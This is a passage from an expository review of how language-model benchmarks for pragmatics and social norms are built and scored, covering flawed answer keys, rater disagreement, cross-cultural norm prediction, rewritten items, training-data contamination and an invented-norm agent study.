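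They then asked GPT-4o for five new wordings of each clean item and checked a random 15% of them by hand. All five models' scores fluctuated, though only a chart shows by how much, and the researchers conclude that the models depend on particular wordings. Some of the fluctuation may instead come from errors that the rewording introduced. Balepur and colleagues asked three newer models, including GPT-5.2, to correct the writing errors in TruthfulQA items, and their toolkit flagged a new error in 56 to 68% of the rewritten items.

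### Whether the cleaning favoured the models

Removing items judged faulty can raise a model's score without improving the test. Suppose a test has no faults and a model gets 800 of its 1,000 items right. Reviewers study the 200 mistakes, wrongly decide that 50 of the items are unfair, and discard them. The score rises from 80% to 84.2% (800 out of 950).

Audits that check only the models' mistakes can miss faulty items. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned parts of fifteen general benchmarks by inspecting only the items that at least one model got wrong. This saves a lot of work but, as they point out, it misses any faulty item on which every model agrees with the key, so their count of faults is a lower bound. The audit can therefore remove faulty items that lowered every model's score while leaving in all those that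 raised every model's score.

Mousavi and colleagues avoided the worst of this by reviewing every item. Their figures imply that o1-preview had matched the key on about half of the items they removed, so they did not only delete its mistakes. Still, they removed roughly 72% of the items it had got wrong and 19% of those it had got right. Real faults in the items would produce such a difference, but so would bias in reviewers who knew which items the models had failed. Mousavi and colleagues describe the models' answers as "diagnostic signals" for finding flaws, and do not say whether the reviewers could see them. The 92% would be more convincing if the reviewers were known not to have seen the answers.

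Some support comes from an earlier study, *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (Palta, Balepur and colleagues, 2024), which selected doubtful items without using any model's answers. The study used 125 items from Social IQa and 125 from CommonsenseQA, a test of general everyday knowledge. Five people rated each option from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Nobody rated more than one option of the same question, so the raters judged each answer on its own.

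In one item, Ash has made up for a failed test by retaking it, and the question is how Ash will feel. Raters gave "proud" the highest average rating, 4.8, compared with 4.2 for "relieved" and 3.6 for "accomplished", but the key has a different answer. In both benchmarks, the key differed from the highest-rated option in 22.4% of the sampled items. Palta and colleagues inspected these items and found that most were ambiguous or had an option that did not fit the question. Most of the other items they inspected had no prominent problem.

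GPT-4 agreed with the key on 53.8% of the doubtful Social IQa items and 89.9% of the rest. Leaving out the doubtful items would have raised its overall score by about eight points, from 81.7% to 89.9%. In the audit by Mousavi and colleagues, a slightly older version of GPT-4's score rose nine points, from 81% to 90%. The similarity suggests that reviewers who favoured the models were not the main cause of the rise, although Palta and colleagues had only a small sample.

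A key with a lower rating than another option may still be right. Palta and colleagues also showed people whole questions with all the options, and the majority chose the key in over 87% of cases. So for roughly one item in ten, the majority chose the key even though another option had a higher average rating. An average of only five ratings per option is noisy, and raters on Social IQa agreed only moderately (0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Some mismatches may also reflect legitimate disagreement about how people feel and behave.

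People matched the key on 71.2% of the doubtful Social IQa items and 94.4% of the others. The nine models averaged 53.8% and 84.1%, a larger difference than people showed. The doubtful items would therefore widen the apparent gap between people and models on the benchmark as a whole.

Some answer keys are clearly wrong rather than debatable. *Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering* reports that almost 6% of the Social-IQ questions reused in IntentBench, a newer collection, are broken. Some have "this is a test" or "N/A (Wrong video clip)" marked as the correct answer, and some list nearly the same option twice but accept only one. A model that chose these answers would have to be imitating the key or guessing.

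### Matching answers to the key

Exact string matching can mark a correct answer wrong even when the answer key is correct. ToMi asks where objects are and scores answers this way. About 30% of the answers it marked wrong were less specific than the key, for instance naming the right room when the key named the container in that room. The questions included no instruction on how precise the answer had to be.

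ToMi also had wrong answer keys, on 50 of the 600 questions that Mousavi and colleagues checked. When they corrected the items and accepted answers such as the correct room, GPT-4's score rose from 70% to 85% and o1-preview's from 76% to 86%. They made these changes together, so the effect of each is unknown.

FauxPas-EAI scores answers by Levenshtein distance, the number of letters that must change to turn one answer into another. This penalises good paraphrases and can reward a wrong answer that is spelled like the right one. These scores agreed less with human scores (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement) than GPT-4o's scores did (0.89).

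The faux pas test has four questions per story. GPT-4 answered 82% of the questions correctly but got all four right in only 39% of the stories. Most of this drop comes from requiring four correct answers per story, because a model with an independent 82% chance on each question would get all four right in 0.82⁴, or 45%, of the stories. The scores imply about 32 wrong answers spread over 27 stories, so GPT-4 missed only one question in most of the stories it failed. A model that overlooked the faux pas altogether would more likely have missed several.

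How the questions were asked also affected the results. Researchers usually put each question to the model in a new conversation, while a person taking the clinical test hears the questions in order and remembers the earlier answers. When Mousavi and colleagues kept all the questions about a story in one conversation, the number of stories on which GPT-4 answered every question correctly rose from 16 to 27, out of the 40 that had passed the audit. The number for o1-preview stayed at 16.

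Mousavi and colleagues conclude that asking questions separately underestimates what models can do. This is clearly true of GPT-4 on the faux pas stories. On the corrected ToMi stories, asking the questions in a shared conversation raised GPT-3.5's score from 73% to 84% and o1-preview's from 86% to 91%, but lowered the scores of the other three models, including GPT-4, by two or three points.

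## Averages, disagreement and comparison with people

Mousavi and colleagues could correct ToMi's answer key because each story determines where the object is, regardless of what anyone thinks. Whether it is appropriate to read in church does depend on what people think, and it would become inappropriate if nearly everyone came to object to it. Once the builders of a norm test have fixed any plain labelling errors, the answer key is a summary of what some group of people said.

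### What an average leaves out

Suppose people rate two acts from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Half of them give the first act a 4 and the other half give it a 5. Half give the second act a 0 and the other half give it a 9. Both acts have a mean of 4.5, but people agree that the first is borderline, while half of them find the second extremely inappropriate. A chatbot should warn its user about the second act, but a test scored against the mean cannot show whether it would.

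A majority label loses even more information than an average does. If 55% of people accept an act, the answer key lists it as "acceptable", just as it would if everyone accepted it, and the other 45% count as wrong. On a test made up of such items, people would score 55% on average, and a model that always predicted the majority view would score 100%. The model would not necessarily understand the norms better than people do, because those who disagree with the majority may know that they are in the minority.

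"Human level" is therefore ambiguous on tests of pragmatics too. The people who took Ruis and colleagues' implicature test averaged 86.2%. If five such people answered each item independently and the majority decided, the panel would score about 98%. A model that scored 92% would then be better than the average person but worse than the panel. A real panel would score lower, since people tend to get the same ambiguous items wrong.

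### Predicting the average American rating

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with individual people. It used a January 2023 survey in which 555 people in the United States rated everyday behaviour on a scale from 0 to 9. The survey combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, flirting and reading, with 15 situations, such as a job interview, a bus and a church, to make 555 scenarios. Each person rated 50 scenarios, and each scenario received about 40 ratings.

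The researchers described the survey to GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, and asked it to estimate the average rating to two decimal places. They asked five times per scenario and averaged the answers. They then calculated the mean distance between the group's average ratings and those given by the model and each participant. GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points, less than any of the 555 participants. In August 2025 the researchers repeated the test with three newer models, all since replaced. For the last column of the table, the models' estimates were rounded to whole numbers, the only ratings participants could give.

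| Model | Mean error in points | Participants it beat (%) | Participants it beat after rounding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1 | 97.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0 | 96.0 |

GPT-5 had a larger mean error than GPT-4.5, although its estimates correlated slightly better with the human averages. Rating everything a point too low increases a model's mean error but does not lower its correlation.

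The models shared some mistakes. All four overestimated how acceptable people find kissing at the cinema (people averaged 4.6, and the models' estimates were 6.1 to 7.5) and underestimated how acceptable they find mumbling there (people averaged 4.0, and the models' estimates were 1.0 to 1.9). Strimling and colleagues suggest that stories may show a lot of kissing in cinemas and little of the annoyance it causes. Mumbling usually sounds rude, but it is the most considerate way to talk during a film. Three of the four models also rated reading in church too low, perhaps because people had hymns and scripture in mind. The other models did not share GPT-4.5's largest error, which was to rate waving to a friend in one's own room 3.0, compared with people's 7.7. They were all within 1.2 points of people's rating.

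Across all the scenarios, the errors of any two models correlated at 0.29 to 0.60. Strimling and colleagues see this as a sign of a possible limit on what models can learn about norms from text. Some of the correlation, however, comes from error in the average ratings the models are compared with. An average of 40 ratings is off by about 0.3 points, and whenever it is too high, every model looks too low. This alone would produce a correlation of roughly 0.1.

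### Two different tasks

Strimling and colleagues discuss a flaw in their comparison of models with individuals. They asked the models to predict the average rating, but asked participants for their own ratings. If the average for reading on a bus is 6, a participant who rates it 9 is counted as three points off, even if they know the average exactly.

The size of this handicap is easy to estimate. If the ratings of a scenario follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a person's expected distance from the mean is:

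σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

The survey's averages had a typical standard error of 0.32, and multiplying that by the square root of the sample size, 40, gives a standard deviation of about 2. The average participant should therefore be about 1.6 points from the mean, because people disagree. An estimate that is off by a whole point is still much closer to the mean than that.

The percentages make the lead look even more decisive, because each participant's error is an average over 50 scenarios. If people differed only by random scatter, most would have mean errors between 1.3 and 1.9, and a model with an error of 1.2 would beat about 99% of them. Real participants varied more, and about 4% had errors no larger than 0.95. Even so, the percentile depends heavily on how much people's opinions differ, and that difference has little to do with how well they know the norm.

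Strimling and colleagues reply that participants who rate appropriateness are reporting how they perceive a standard their society shares, not just a personal preference. On this view, each rating is an estimate of the same thing the model estimates. The survey design gives this some support, because participants rated how appropriate the behaviour was, not whether they liked it. But even a participant who is estimating the standard has no reason to aim for the average rating. A person who would give "read in church" a 3 for a novel and a 9 for a hymn book may pick one of those ratings, while a model that has to predict the average does best with a rating in between. Strimling and colleagues agree that future studies could also give people the prediction task.

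### Differences between societies

A model could predict American averages fairly well by knowing what people think almost everywhere, for example that laughing suits a party better than a funeral. Testing whether it knows how norms differ between countries requires asking the same questions in many of them. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours in 10 situations. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models to estimate each society's average for each of the 150 combinations of behaviour and situation.

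They measured two kinds of accuracy. The first is how well a model identifies which scenarios people within a society find more acceptable. The second is how well it identifies which societies are stricter about a single scenario, such as kissing in a public park. The table gives the average correlation for each. The fourth column compares how much the models' estimates and the survey's averages varied between societies.

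| Model | Correlation within a society | Correlation across societies | Variation between societies (% of the survey's) | Respondents it beat in an average society (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 49 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 43 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 47 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 47 | 58 |

All four models greatly understated the differences between societies and were poor at identifying which were stricter. Survey noise cannot explain the low correlations, because predicting every society's true average would still have given a correlation of about 0.90.

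Claude Opus 4.6 beat more respondents than any other model but had the lowest correlation across societies. A model can evidently beat most individuals in a country while predicting poorly how that country differs from others. A benchmark that averages accuracy over countries can hide this weakness if most of its acts would get the same answer anywhere.

The models beat fewer people here than in the American study. One likely reason is that their estimates were more extreme than the respondents' ratings and also harsher, by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a scale from -2.5 to 2.5. Both faults increase a model's distance from the average but have little effect on the correlations.

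Accuracy across societies depended on the behaviour. GPT-5 reached 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over what is vulgar, though they had data on only 15 behaviours. Errors were smaller for more developed societies, but most of that difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for how unusual a society's norms were and how much its average ratings varied between scenarios.

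Prompts in the local language helped a little. For 16 societies and 30 scenarios, they raised the correlation across societies by 0.04 to 0.12 and closed 22 to 69% of the gap in variation. But models can vary their answers more without becoming more accurate. The researchers also asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four languages. Using each society's own language brought the differences between the estimates closer to the survey's in only two of the models, and by margins small enough to be chance. Respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the measured difference between the two countries in English or Arabic.

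The survey's samples were also not nationally representative, and on average 70% of a society's respondents were students. The high share of students probably matters less than it seems, since asking GPT-5 to predict students' ratings only raised the correlation between its predictions and those ratings from 0.28 to 0.30.

Many norm tests name no country. When Eriksson and colleagues left the society out of the prompt, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own ratings for the United States, and the fourth model's were closest to its ratings for Australia.

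### Expected reactions to a broken norm

People also share expectations, which researchers call metanorms, about who may object when someone breaks a norm, and how. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) took 450 violations from Social Chemistry 101, such as a man wearing his brother's underwear. They asked 871 people how family and close friends, acquaintances, and strangers would respond, and how they should. The options included doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the person, keeping away and telling an authority.

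People expected more restraint from those who knew the person less well. "Do nothing" made up 22% of the reactions they predicted for family and close friends, 38% for acquaintances and 60% for strangers. The six models, which included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, predicted more punishment than people did, mainly gossip and verbal confrontation. People also predicted fairly often that family and friends would feel shame or guilt themselves, but the models rarely did.

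Rai and colleagues then reduced the question to whether an observer would impose any sanction. They scored the models with F1, which penalizes both missed sanctions and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The average was 0.48 for strangers. For family and close friends, they report about 0.8 in one passage and 0.69 in another, both well above the average for strangers.

People and models had the same task in this study, predicting how others would react, but each model gave one answer per scenario, while people's answers varied. If 40% of people expect gossip in every scenario and the rest are split among other reactions, a model that always names the most likely reaction will predict gossip every time. This could partly explain why models predicted gossip too often. It cannot explain why they expected too many sanctions from strangers, because the most likely reaction there was to do nothing.

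The answer key also records raters' expectations rather than anyone's actual behaviour. Rai and colleagues point out that people often overestimate how strictly others enforce norms. If the raters did this, the models would be even further from real behaviour than from the raters' answers. Some scenarios had only three raters, so two people could make a majority.

### Whose judgements the labels record

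The labels in Social Chemistry 101, the source of those violations, come from an even narrower base. All its annotators lived in the United States and worked between November 2019 and May 2020. Most of its rules of thumb have labels from only one person each, so those labels are neither majority views nor averages.

For 400 of the rules, 50 annotators each estimated what share of people would agree. For *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) obtained these annotators' ages, incomes and other details from the dataset's creators and compared each group's most common answers with those of 11 models, all since replaced. Nine models answered most like annotators aged 18 to 29, and two most like those in their thirties.

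The result for income is less clear. Eight models were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000 and three to the lowest band, under $30,000. Only 100 people annotated the 400 rules, so some of the groups must have been small. All 11 models were also closest to people who had never married and had no children, but these are probably mostly the same people as the young annotators.

These comparisons show whose answers the models matched. Each rule's single label reflects the views of whoever happened to label it. The annotators' estimates for the 400 rules agreed no better than chance (-0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so for questions like this one, a different annotator would often have given a different label.

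### Scoring against the spread of opinion

Researchers can avoid choosing one answer by using the whole distribution of ratings as the key and asking the model to predict it. If pᵢ is the share of people who choose rating i and qᵢ is the model's estimate of that share, the total variation distance is:

½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

A measure of overlap such as total variation distance is 0 when two distributions match perfectly and 1 when they do not overlap. Suppose half of the people rate an act 1 and half rate it 8. A model that predicts half 4s and half 5s gets the worst possible score, but so does one that predicts half 2s and half 7s, which is clearly a better guess. The earth mover's distance accounts for this by measuring the average distance that ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, which is 3 points for the first guess and 1 for the second.

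How well a model reproduces human disagreement also depends on how it is asked. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, had 727 Americans rate 144 moral scenarios from -4 to 4, then tried five ways of getting four models to reproduce the spread of ratings. A common method, asking a model the same question hundreds of times and treating the answers as a population, was among the least accurate because models tend to repeat the same answers. Asking what share of people would choose each rating, or asking for the mean and standard deviation, generally worked better. No method was best for every model, and Qwen3-32B gave usable shares for only 81 of the scenarios. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation correlated at 0.53 with the real ones, so they roughly indicated where people disagree.

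Giving people and models the same task would make the comparison with individuals fairer. In a survey like the American one, half of the participants could rate the scenarios while the other half predicted the average rating. The agreement question in Social Chemistry 101 comes close to this, since the annotators also estimated other people's views. However, Galarnyk and colleagues scored the models against the annotators' most common guess, not against the share of people who agreed. For written answers, *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* proposes a way to compare any two responses to a dilemma, so the agreement between two people can serve as a baseline for the agreement between a model and a person.

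Disagreement also limits how high a score can go, and the limit differs for people and models. For a person, the limit is how well one rater agrees with the rest. Eriksson and colleagues and Rai and colleagues both estimated this by comparing each rater with a key built only from the other raters' ratings. A model that predicts averages can score higher, up to a limit set by the sampling error in those averages.

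Dillion and colleagues measured this error by repeatedly splitting their raters into random halves. The two halves' averages differed by 0.23 points on average. A perfect model would differ from the average of all the raters by less, about 0.12 points, because each half contains fewer ratings and both halves add error to the difference. GPT-5's typical error, the square root of its mean squared error, was 1.0, even though its ratings correlated with people's at 0.97. In the American survey, a perfect model would have been off by about 0.26 points. GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68, so it still had plenty of room to improve even though it beat every participant.

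The models that Dillion and colleagues tested made larger errors on scenarios where people disagreed more. This is partly because an average of scattered ratings is less precise, but these scenarios may also be harder to judge. Reporting contested and uncontested items separately, each with its own limit, would help distinguish these two explanations.

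## Rewritten and newly made items

A model that has memorised the question "Do you want to have dinner tonight?" and its answer may do worse when the exchange is reworded. Researchers can therefore check a score by rewording the items while keeping the right answers the same. Reworded items that are also kept out of training data are called held-out rewrites. Scores on these should drop if the model relied on the old wording and stay about the same if it works out what the speaker means.

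In the original dinner item, the reply to the invitation is "I have an exam tomorrow." In a rewrite, Priya could ask Tom whether he feels like eating out this evening, and Tom could say that his chemistry final starts at eight in the morning. The names, setting and nearly all the words are new, but his reply still means "no".

A rewrite can easily change more than its writer intended. If Priya now suggests a coffee instead of a meal, Tom's reply may well mean yes, since people drink coffee to stay awake and study. If the exam is moved to next week, his reply hardly implies anything. Someone has to check that each rewritten item still has the same answer as the original.

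### Degrees of novelty

New items differ in how much they share with the old ones.

| Type of item | Example based on the dinner item | What it shares with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Invited to eat out this evening, Tom says his final is in the morning | The situation and the inference |
| New item from the same template | Invited to a film on Sunday, Tom says his essay is due on Monday | The pattern of an invitation followed by a duty the next day |
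| Wholly new item | Asked whether he liked a friend's play, Tom says the costumes were lovely | Only the need to work out an implied answer |
| Private item | Any of these, kept unpublished | Depends on how its writer made it |

Remembering only the original words doesn't help a model answer a new item made from the same template. But the model could still answer correctly with a rule of thumb that doesn't involve the costumes, such as "a duty after an invitation means no".

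*Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2025) expanded 25 items from a test for children into 2,250. In one original item, a customer in a shoe shop is asked what they would like to buy, and the child has to notice that "a pair of shoes" is a silly answer, unlike "a pair of trainers". GPT-4 turned each item into a template and wrote four new conversations from it, such as one in a toy shop with the answers "a toy" and "a teddy bear". It then reworded each question twice, which made 375 items. Two of the researchers checked these by hand, and six combinations of speakers' names brought the total to 2,250.

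Treating the 2,250 items as independent makes the results look more precise than they are. OLMo-1B, a small open model, got 79% right. If the items were independent, the standard error of that figure would be about 0.9 points. If the model got either all or none of the items from each template right, there would in effect be only 25 items, and the standard error would be about 8 points. The true standard error lies between these two figures.

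Private items give the best protection against leaks, but testing a model through a company's service still means sending the company the questions. Outsiders cannot check a private answer key, so a mistake like the one about the family still "shopping around" for a school could go unnoticed for years. Private items can also contain the same giveaway wording as public ones.

### Why a score falls

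Memorisation of the original items is only one possible reason why a model scores lower on rewritten ones. The new wording may be harder, or the rewrite may have changed the meaning so that the old answer is now wrong. If a language model wrote the new version, its style may also affect scores, for example because it uses longer sentences or vaguer words.

Reddy M and Karmakar replaced direct mentions with indirect references in 100 MMLU questions. Six models' scores fell by 7.0 points on average, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. Someone who had never seen the questions might also do worse when a question describes a thing instead of naming it, so these figures alone do not measure memorisation.

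Giving both versions to people helps to separate the causes. Suppose a model falls from 90% to 80%, and people fall from 92% to 86%:

(90 − 80) − (92 − 86) = 4

If the rewriting made the items harder for the model and for people by the same amount, it accounts for six of the ten points the model lost, and only four need an explanation specific to the model. Comparing the model with people also helps account for items whose right answer changed in the rewriting. If this happened to six items in every hundred and nobody corrected the key, careful readers would lose six points, and so would a model that understood everything.

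The remaining four points may come from memorisation, from the model coping less well than people with unusual phrasing, or even from chance. If the 200 items in each version are treated as separate samples, the model's ten-point fall has a margin of error of about seven points. The assumption of equal difficulty can also fail, because a model that already scores close to chance has few points to lose.

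*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared published and new items in 2023, using models that are now outdated. It added five new faux pas stories to ten published ones, and also included new items for two other clinical tests that require open answers. Respondents explain hints in one of these tests and, in the other, why a character says something that isn't literally true.

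People found the new faux pas stories slightly easier than the old ones, while GPT-3.5 found them harder. GPT-3.5 had scored close to zero on the old stories, so lost familiarity is very unlikely to explain its drop. GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B showed no reliable difference between the two sets. People and Llama 2 70B both did better on the new hints than on the old ones. Since people improved too, the new hints were probably just easier. Without the human scores, Llama 2 70B's improvement might have suggested a problem with the old items or with the model.

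New stories could not fix a weakness in the faux pas comparison. The researchers scored only the last question, whether the speaker knew the fact that made the remark hurtful, and the right answer was always "no". A model that answered "no" every time would get full marks on both old and new stories. The researchers acknowledge that new items are a weak control for tests with such a regular structure. The old items also always came first in the same conversation, so a model or a person could practise on them before reaching the new ones.

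### Faux pas stories written by models

Early language models lacked the skill to write good new items. Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg (2023), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Perform on Faux Pas Tests?*, first gave 14 models the standard clinical set. The best two, both versions of Flan-T5, answered all the questions correctly on four of the ten faux pas stories, while children aged nine to eleven average 8.2.

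They then asked four models to write 20 new stories each, half of them with a faux pas. The instructions included a definition, examples and a list of pitfalls. An expert in language processing and a clinical psychologist judged the results and accepted eight of ChatGPT's faux pas stories and none of GPT-3's. In GPT-3's stories, people were rude or embarrassed, but not because a speaker lacked some piece of information. The two Flan-T5 models produced no usable stories.

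All eight of ChatGPT's stories were explicit about what the speaker knew. One states that the speaker had made the remark "not realizing that the woman was one of the guests", which a clinical story leaves the reader to work out. When the test asks whether the speaker knew, a model only has to find the sentence that contains the answer. Shapira and colleagues asked for implicit versions, but the models either changed nothing or deleted the explanation, so the reader also could not know that the woman was there.

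The study that produced the new stories corrected some by hand and released them, but did not test models on any of them. The 44-story FauxPas-EAI set includes a few stories of this kind, but experts wrote most of it. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, the best of 15 models did worse on that set than a rule that always gives the most common answer.

The models are obsolete, but anyone who has a model write new test items still risks getting explicit stories. A model that has memorized the clinical stories can't rely on memory for the new ones, but its score may stay the same because explicit stories are easier. Testing people on both sets might reveal this, because their scores should rise on the explicit stories unless they were already close to perfect.

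### WinoWhat

Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, paraphrased items from WinoGrande and searched for the items in training data. WinoGrande tests everyday knowledge by having a model fill a blank with one of two words from the sentence. An item might read, "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because the _ was too big." Some items require social knowledge and others knowledge of objects, numbers, space or time.

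Five language models rewrote each of the 1,267 items in the validation set, the part with public answers, so that the blank came at the end. The researchers picked the best version of each and corrected 433 by hand. They also discarded 82 items because the originals were faulty. Three annotators then looked at 100 rewrites, and all three accepted 85. The annotators judged only whether the sentence was grammatical and whether the blank was at the end, not whether the right answer had stayed the same.

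All ten models in the main comparison scored 6 to 12 points lower on the rewrites. Llama 2 70B, the best of them, fell from 78% to 70%. Scores on items that need social knowledge fell by about as much as scores on the rest.

To test whether memorisation was responsible, Gevers and colleagues examined two older model families with public training data. They found no complete WinoGrande item in the data for the Pythia models, yet the largest Pythia model's accuracy still fell from 63% to 52%, barely better than guessing. The data for the first Llama models contained 22 of the items, each once, mostly because academic papers had quoted them as examples. Those models did not do reliably better on the 22 items than on the others, but with so few items the comparison could detect only a large effect. The search would also have missed paraphrases.

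They also rewrote 100 items from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers are private, and 100 from the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older test that circulates widely online. The table gives the ten models' average accuracy, calculated from their individual scores.

| Items | Original (%) | Rewritten (%) | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, public answers | 68.7 | 59.4 | 9.3 |
| WinoGrande, private answers | 67.9 | 58.5 | 9.4 |
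| Winograd Schema Challenge | 81.9 | 58.0 | 23.9 |

Scores on the two WinoGrande sets fell by the same amount, so knowing the published answers cannot explain much of that drop. Scores on the Winograd items fell by over 14 points more, and once rewritten, those items were no easier than the others. This is consistent with memorisation, since earlier research had found 58% of the original Winograd items in one large training corpus. Each set has only 100 items, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

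A change in the scoring most likely explains the general fall of nine points. For the original trophy item, Gevers and colleagues put each word in the blank and compared the probabilities of what follows, "was too big". In the rewritten item the blank is at the end and nothing follows it, so they compared the probabilities of "trophy" and "suitcase" themselves. A model may then prefer a word just because it is more common. Gevers and colleagues consider the new method the better measure of understanding and suggest that it may explain the fall. Rewording the sentences with the blank left in the middle would have shown the effect of the wording alone. They also report no human scores on the rewrites. The results therefore don't show that paraphrasing alone lowers a model's score by nine points, though people often cite such falls as proof of memorisation.

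### When the score does not fall

A model may score as well on rewritten items as on the originals because it is competent or because its training data included paraphrases of the originals. In Singh's programming experiment, models gained almost as much from training when the test tasks were paraphrased as when they were not. An unchanged score therefore shows little more than that the model did not depend on the exact words.

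Training on reworded benchmark items can also raise scores on new items of the same type. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Olmo 3, on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and just as much on the other half, which the model had not seen in any form. A researcher comparing the halves would have found no difference and might have concluded that training had not affected the score.

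Olmo 3 seems to have learned something specific to MuSR, since its accuracy did not rise on another set of detective stories. But it was close to guessing on those stories both before and after training, so they are a poor test of whether the gain carried over. Part of the gain may also come from the worked solutions in the training material, which a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote.

The effect does not require much exposure. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 documents in Olmo 3's training data were equivalent to items in two programming tests. When they mixed reworded MuSR items into training material at that rate, accuracy on unseen MuSR items rose by 10 to 11 points in three models. The best single filter among those developers usually use caught only 6.5% of the equivalent pairs from one programming test and almost none from the other.

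Whether such a gain counts as competence depends on what "new cases of the same kind" means. The model did get better at new MuSR items, so the gain is competence if the kind is "MuSR items". But people almost always use a benchmark to learn how well a model does beyond the benchmark's own items. For pragmatics, the kind should be broad enough to include replies from real conversations, which differ from test items in length, topic and style. Nobody seems to have repeated the MuSR experiment with implicatures or norms.

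### Norms that no model could have memorised

Researchers can avoid the problem of earlier exposure by inventing the norms. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) does this with 48 arbitrary rules. Of these, 38 concern format or stock phrases, such as including a check mark, writing exactly three paragraphs or opening with "Great question!" The other ten use made-up words; one requires everyone to write "plok" instead of "therefore".

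Three AI agents discuss difficult multiple-choice questions over several rounds. Two of them, both running GPT-5 nano, know the rule and always follow it. The third is a newcomer running Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. If its latest message follows the rule, it receives the other agents' answers and reasoning, which help it answer correctly. If not, it receives only the words "No response," with no indication of which rule it broke. Over 50 questions, the newcomer mostly observes at first, then takes part more and more often.

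A newcomer with only a record of its last ten discussions almost never learned the rule, even when the researchers used a Claude Sonnet model. They then added a second step, in which a language model edits the newcomer's message before it goes out. They tried four ways of doing this:

- Direct editing: the model makes the message consistent with transcripts of the other agents.
- Inferring and editing: it first writes down what it thinks the rule is, then applies it.
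- Contrast: it compares messages that followed the rule with messages that the group ignored.
- Theory of mind: it keeps a record of what each of the other agents seems to believe the rule is.

This helped a good deal, but the results varied by model, method and rule. Averaged over the methods, messages followed the rule 68.5% of the time when Gemma 4 31B did the editing, and about 35% of the time with Qwen3 8B or GPT-5 nano. Direct editing was the best method, at 61.4%. Rules that required adding a symbol or a fixed phrase were the easiest to follow, while rules that required a word an exact number of times were followed only 17.2% of the time. Some differences have no obvious reason. For example, with direct editing, Qwen3 8B began its messages with "gramblix" 62.0% of the time when that was the rule, but with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time.

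The second experiment gave individual agents habits that the group did not enforce. For instance, one agent might always include a star, while the rule was to include a lightning bolt. Editing models that followed the rule better also copied more of these habits. In one case, the theory-of-mind method correctly identified the lightning bolt but also included the star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish" as requirements.

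Wynn and colleagues then made copying a disadvantage by limiting the newcomer to 200 words, telling it about the limit and giving the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Accuracy and rule-following both dropped steeply for nearly all methods and models, and Gemma 4 31B, previously the best, lost more than half of its performance on both. A newcomer that understood what the group enforced would have skipped the sonnet. Wynn and colleagues contrast the models with children, who also copy useless actions but do so less when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

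They conclude that current models imitate behaviour without working out which parts of it a group enforces, but the prompts give some reason for caution. The direct-editing prompt requires only a message "consistent with the communication patterns observed in the transcripts" and mentions no rule, so a model that copies the star along with the lightning bolt is following its instructions. The contrast method's editing prompt forbids special characters, although many of the rules require a symbol or an emoji, which may explain some of that method's failures. The prompts for the other three methods also indicate that there is something to find, while the plain newcomer's prompt does not. In LoSoNA, the group-chat test, a similar hint helped some models a great deal.

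There are also no human results. A person who could see only the last ten discussions and got nothing but "No response." might copy the star as well, because leaving it out risks another refusal. The studies of children used different tasks, so they cannot serve as the baseline. The per-rule results cover 71 rules, although the published list has only 48. For 20 of the 23 unlisted rules, the success rate is below 10%.

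### Whether a formatting rule is a social norm

"Include a check mark" may seem an odd social norm, but it qualifies as one because it is a shared standard within the small group of agents. Wynn and colleagues argue that people in real communities enforce many arbitrary rules, such as dress codes and forms of greeting, even though nothing depends on them. Groups also tend to punish violations as these agents do, with silence and exclusion and without explanation.

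However, the "plok" rule lacks much of what makes other norms learnable. A guest in Egypt who notices food left on every plate can guess that it has to do with the host's generosity, and can then work out what to do with a second helping. A model can't infer a similar reason for "plok" and apply it to a new situation. The other agents also have no feelings to hurt and no opinion about the rule, since they refuse only because they are instructed to. A model could fail this test despite having an excellent sense of when to offer condolences, or it might pass and still answer a grieving customer with instructions for a form.

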